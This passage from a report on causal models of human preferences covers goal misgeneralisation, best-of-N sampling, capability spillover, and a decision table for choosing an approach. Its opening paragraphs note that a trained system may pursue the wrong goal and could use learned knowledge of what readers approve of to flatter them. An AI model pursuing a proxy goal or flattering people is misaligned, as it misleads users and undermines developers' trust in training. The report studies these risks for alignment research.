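Moreno Casares admits that a system could represent people's preferences perfectly and still pursue something else. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. Suppose two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun. If a training method may produce any system that performs well in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal.

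A better model of preferences helps here only if developers use it to find training situations in which the two goals require different behaviour. The same model can serve almost any goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model of an environment is enough, without further data, to find good policies for any utility function that depends on its variables. A system that has learned exactly what makes readers approve could use that knowledge to help or flatter them.

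Instead of training a policy to pursue the right goal, developers with an explicit preference model can use best-of-N sampling, generating N answers and using the preference model to choose one. The choice between answers then doesn't depend on whether the system has learned the right goal. But this remains vulnerable to errors in the preference model, and generating N answers takes about N times as much compute as generating one. The approach is also harder to apply to long tasks, where a system may do harm before anyone can compare the results. Moreno Casares leaves open whether a system can learn to pursue its own best estimate of what people want.

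### Whether the work would speed up AI capabilities

Because a causal model is useful for almost any goal, research on learning one could make AI systems more capable without making them safer. In the second post, Moreno Casares estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, at least a 25% chance that causal representation learning would become an important part of future general AI. This was partly a reason for hope, because developers could then reuse the same techniques to learn human values, but progress on these techniques could also speed up AI development. The researchers who argued that scaling leaves models causally confused also expected that removing the confusion could suddenly make a model much more competent.

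Existing methods improve both safety and capabilities. CROME, for example, made a reward model more accurate on safety and reasoning questions. Developers could use such a reward model to train a system that refuses harmful requests more reliably, or one that reasons better.

Limiting the work to preferences reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Recording who judged which answers, collecting comparisons that separate correlated features and auditing optimised systems mainly help researchers learn what people want. A general method for finding causal variables in raw data would have far more uses. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve causal reasoning, so a small project on preferences would probably add little to their progress.

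### Making the decision

The decision depends first on how large a shift the developer expects, because models that use every available feature usually did better than causal ones after the moderate shifts that Nastl and Hardt studied. Optimisation also counts as a shift, even if the users stay the same. The decision also depends on whether the developer can intervene, for example by changing one feature of an answer or choosing who judges it, and whether they can name the likely causes, since methods for finding them in raw data are still unreliable.

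Before committing to a larger project, the developer can run a small trial by picking one suspicious feature and collecting comparisons in which it conflicts with what people are likely to value. About 400 comparisons are enough to measure an ordinary reward model's accuracy to within 5 percentage points. If the reward model does well, a causal model of that feature is probably unnecessary.

| Expected shift | Can the developer intervene? | Can they name the causal features? | Suggested approach |
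|---|---|---|---|
| Very little, with weak optimisation | Either | Either | No causal model |
| A different mix of groups that judge as before | Yes, or the original data were randomised | Yes | A small causal model with new weights for the groups |
| A known correlation may break, perhaps through optimisation | Yes | Yes | A causal model based on targeted comparisons |
| A known correlation may break | No | Yes | A causal diagram to calculate what remains unknown |
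| Moderate, but hard to describe | Yes | No | Broader data, including some from the new setting |
| Large or unpredictable | No | No | Uncertainty penalties, with people making the doubtful decisions |
| People judge differently | Yes | Either | New judgements from the people affected |
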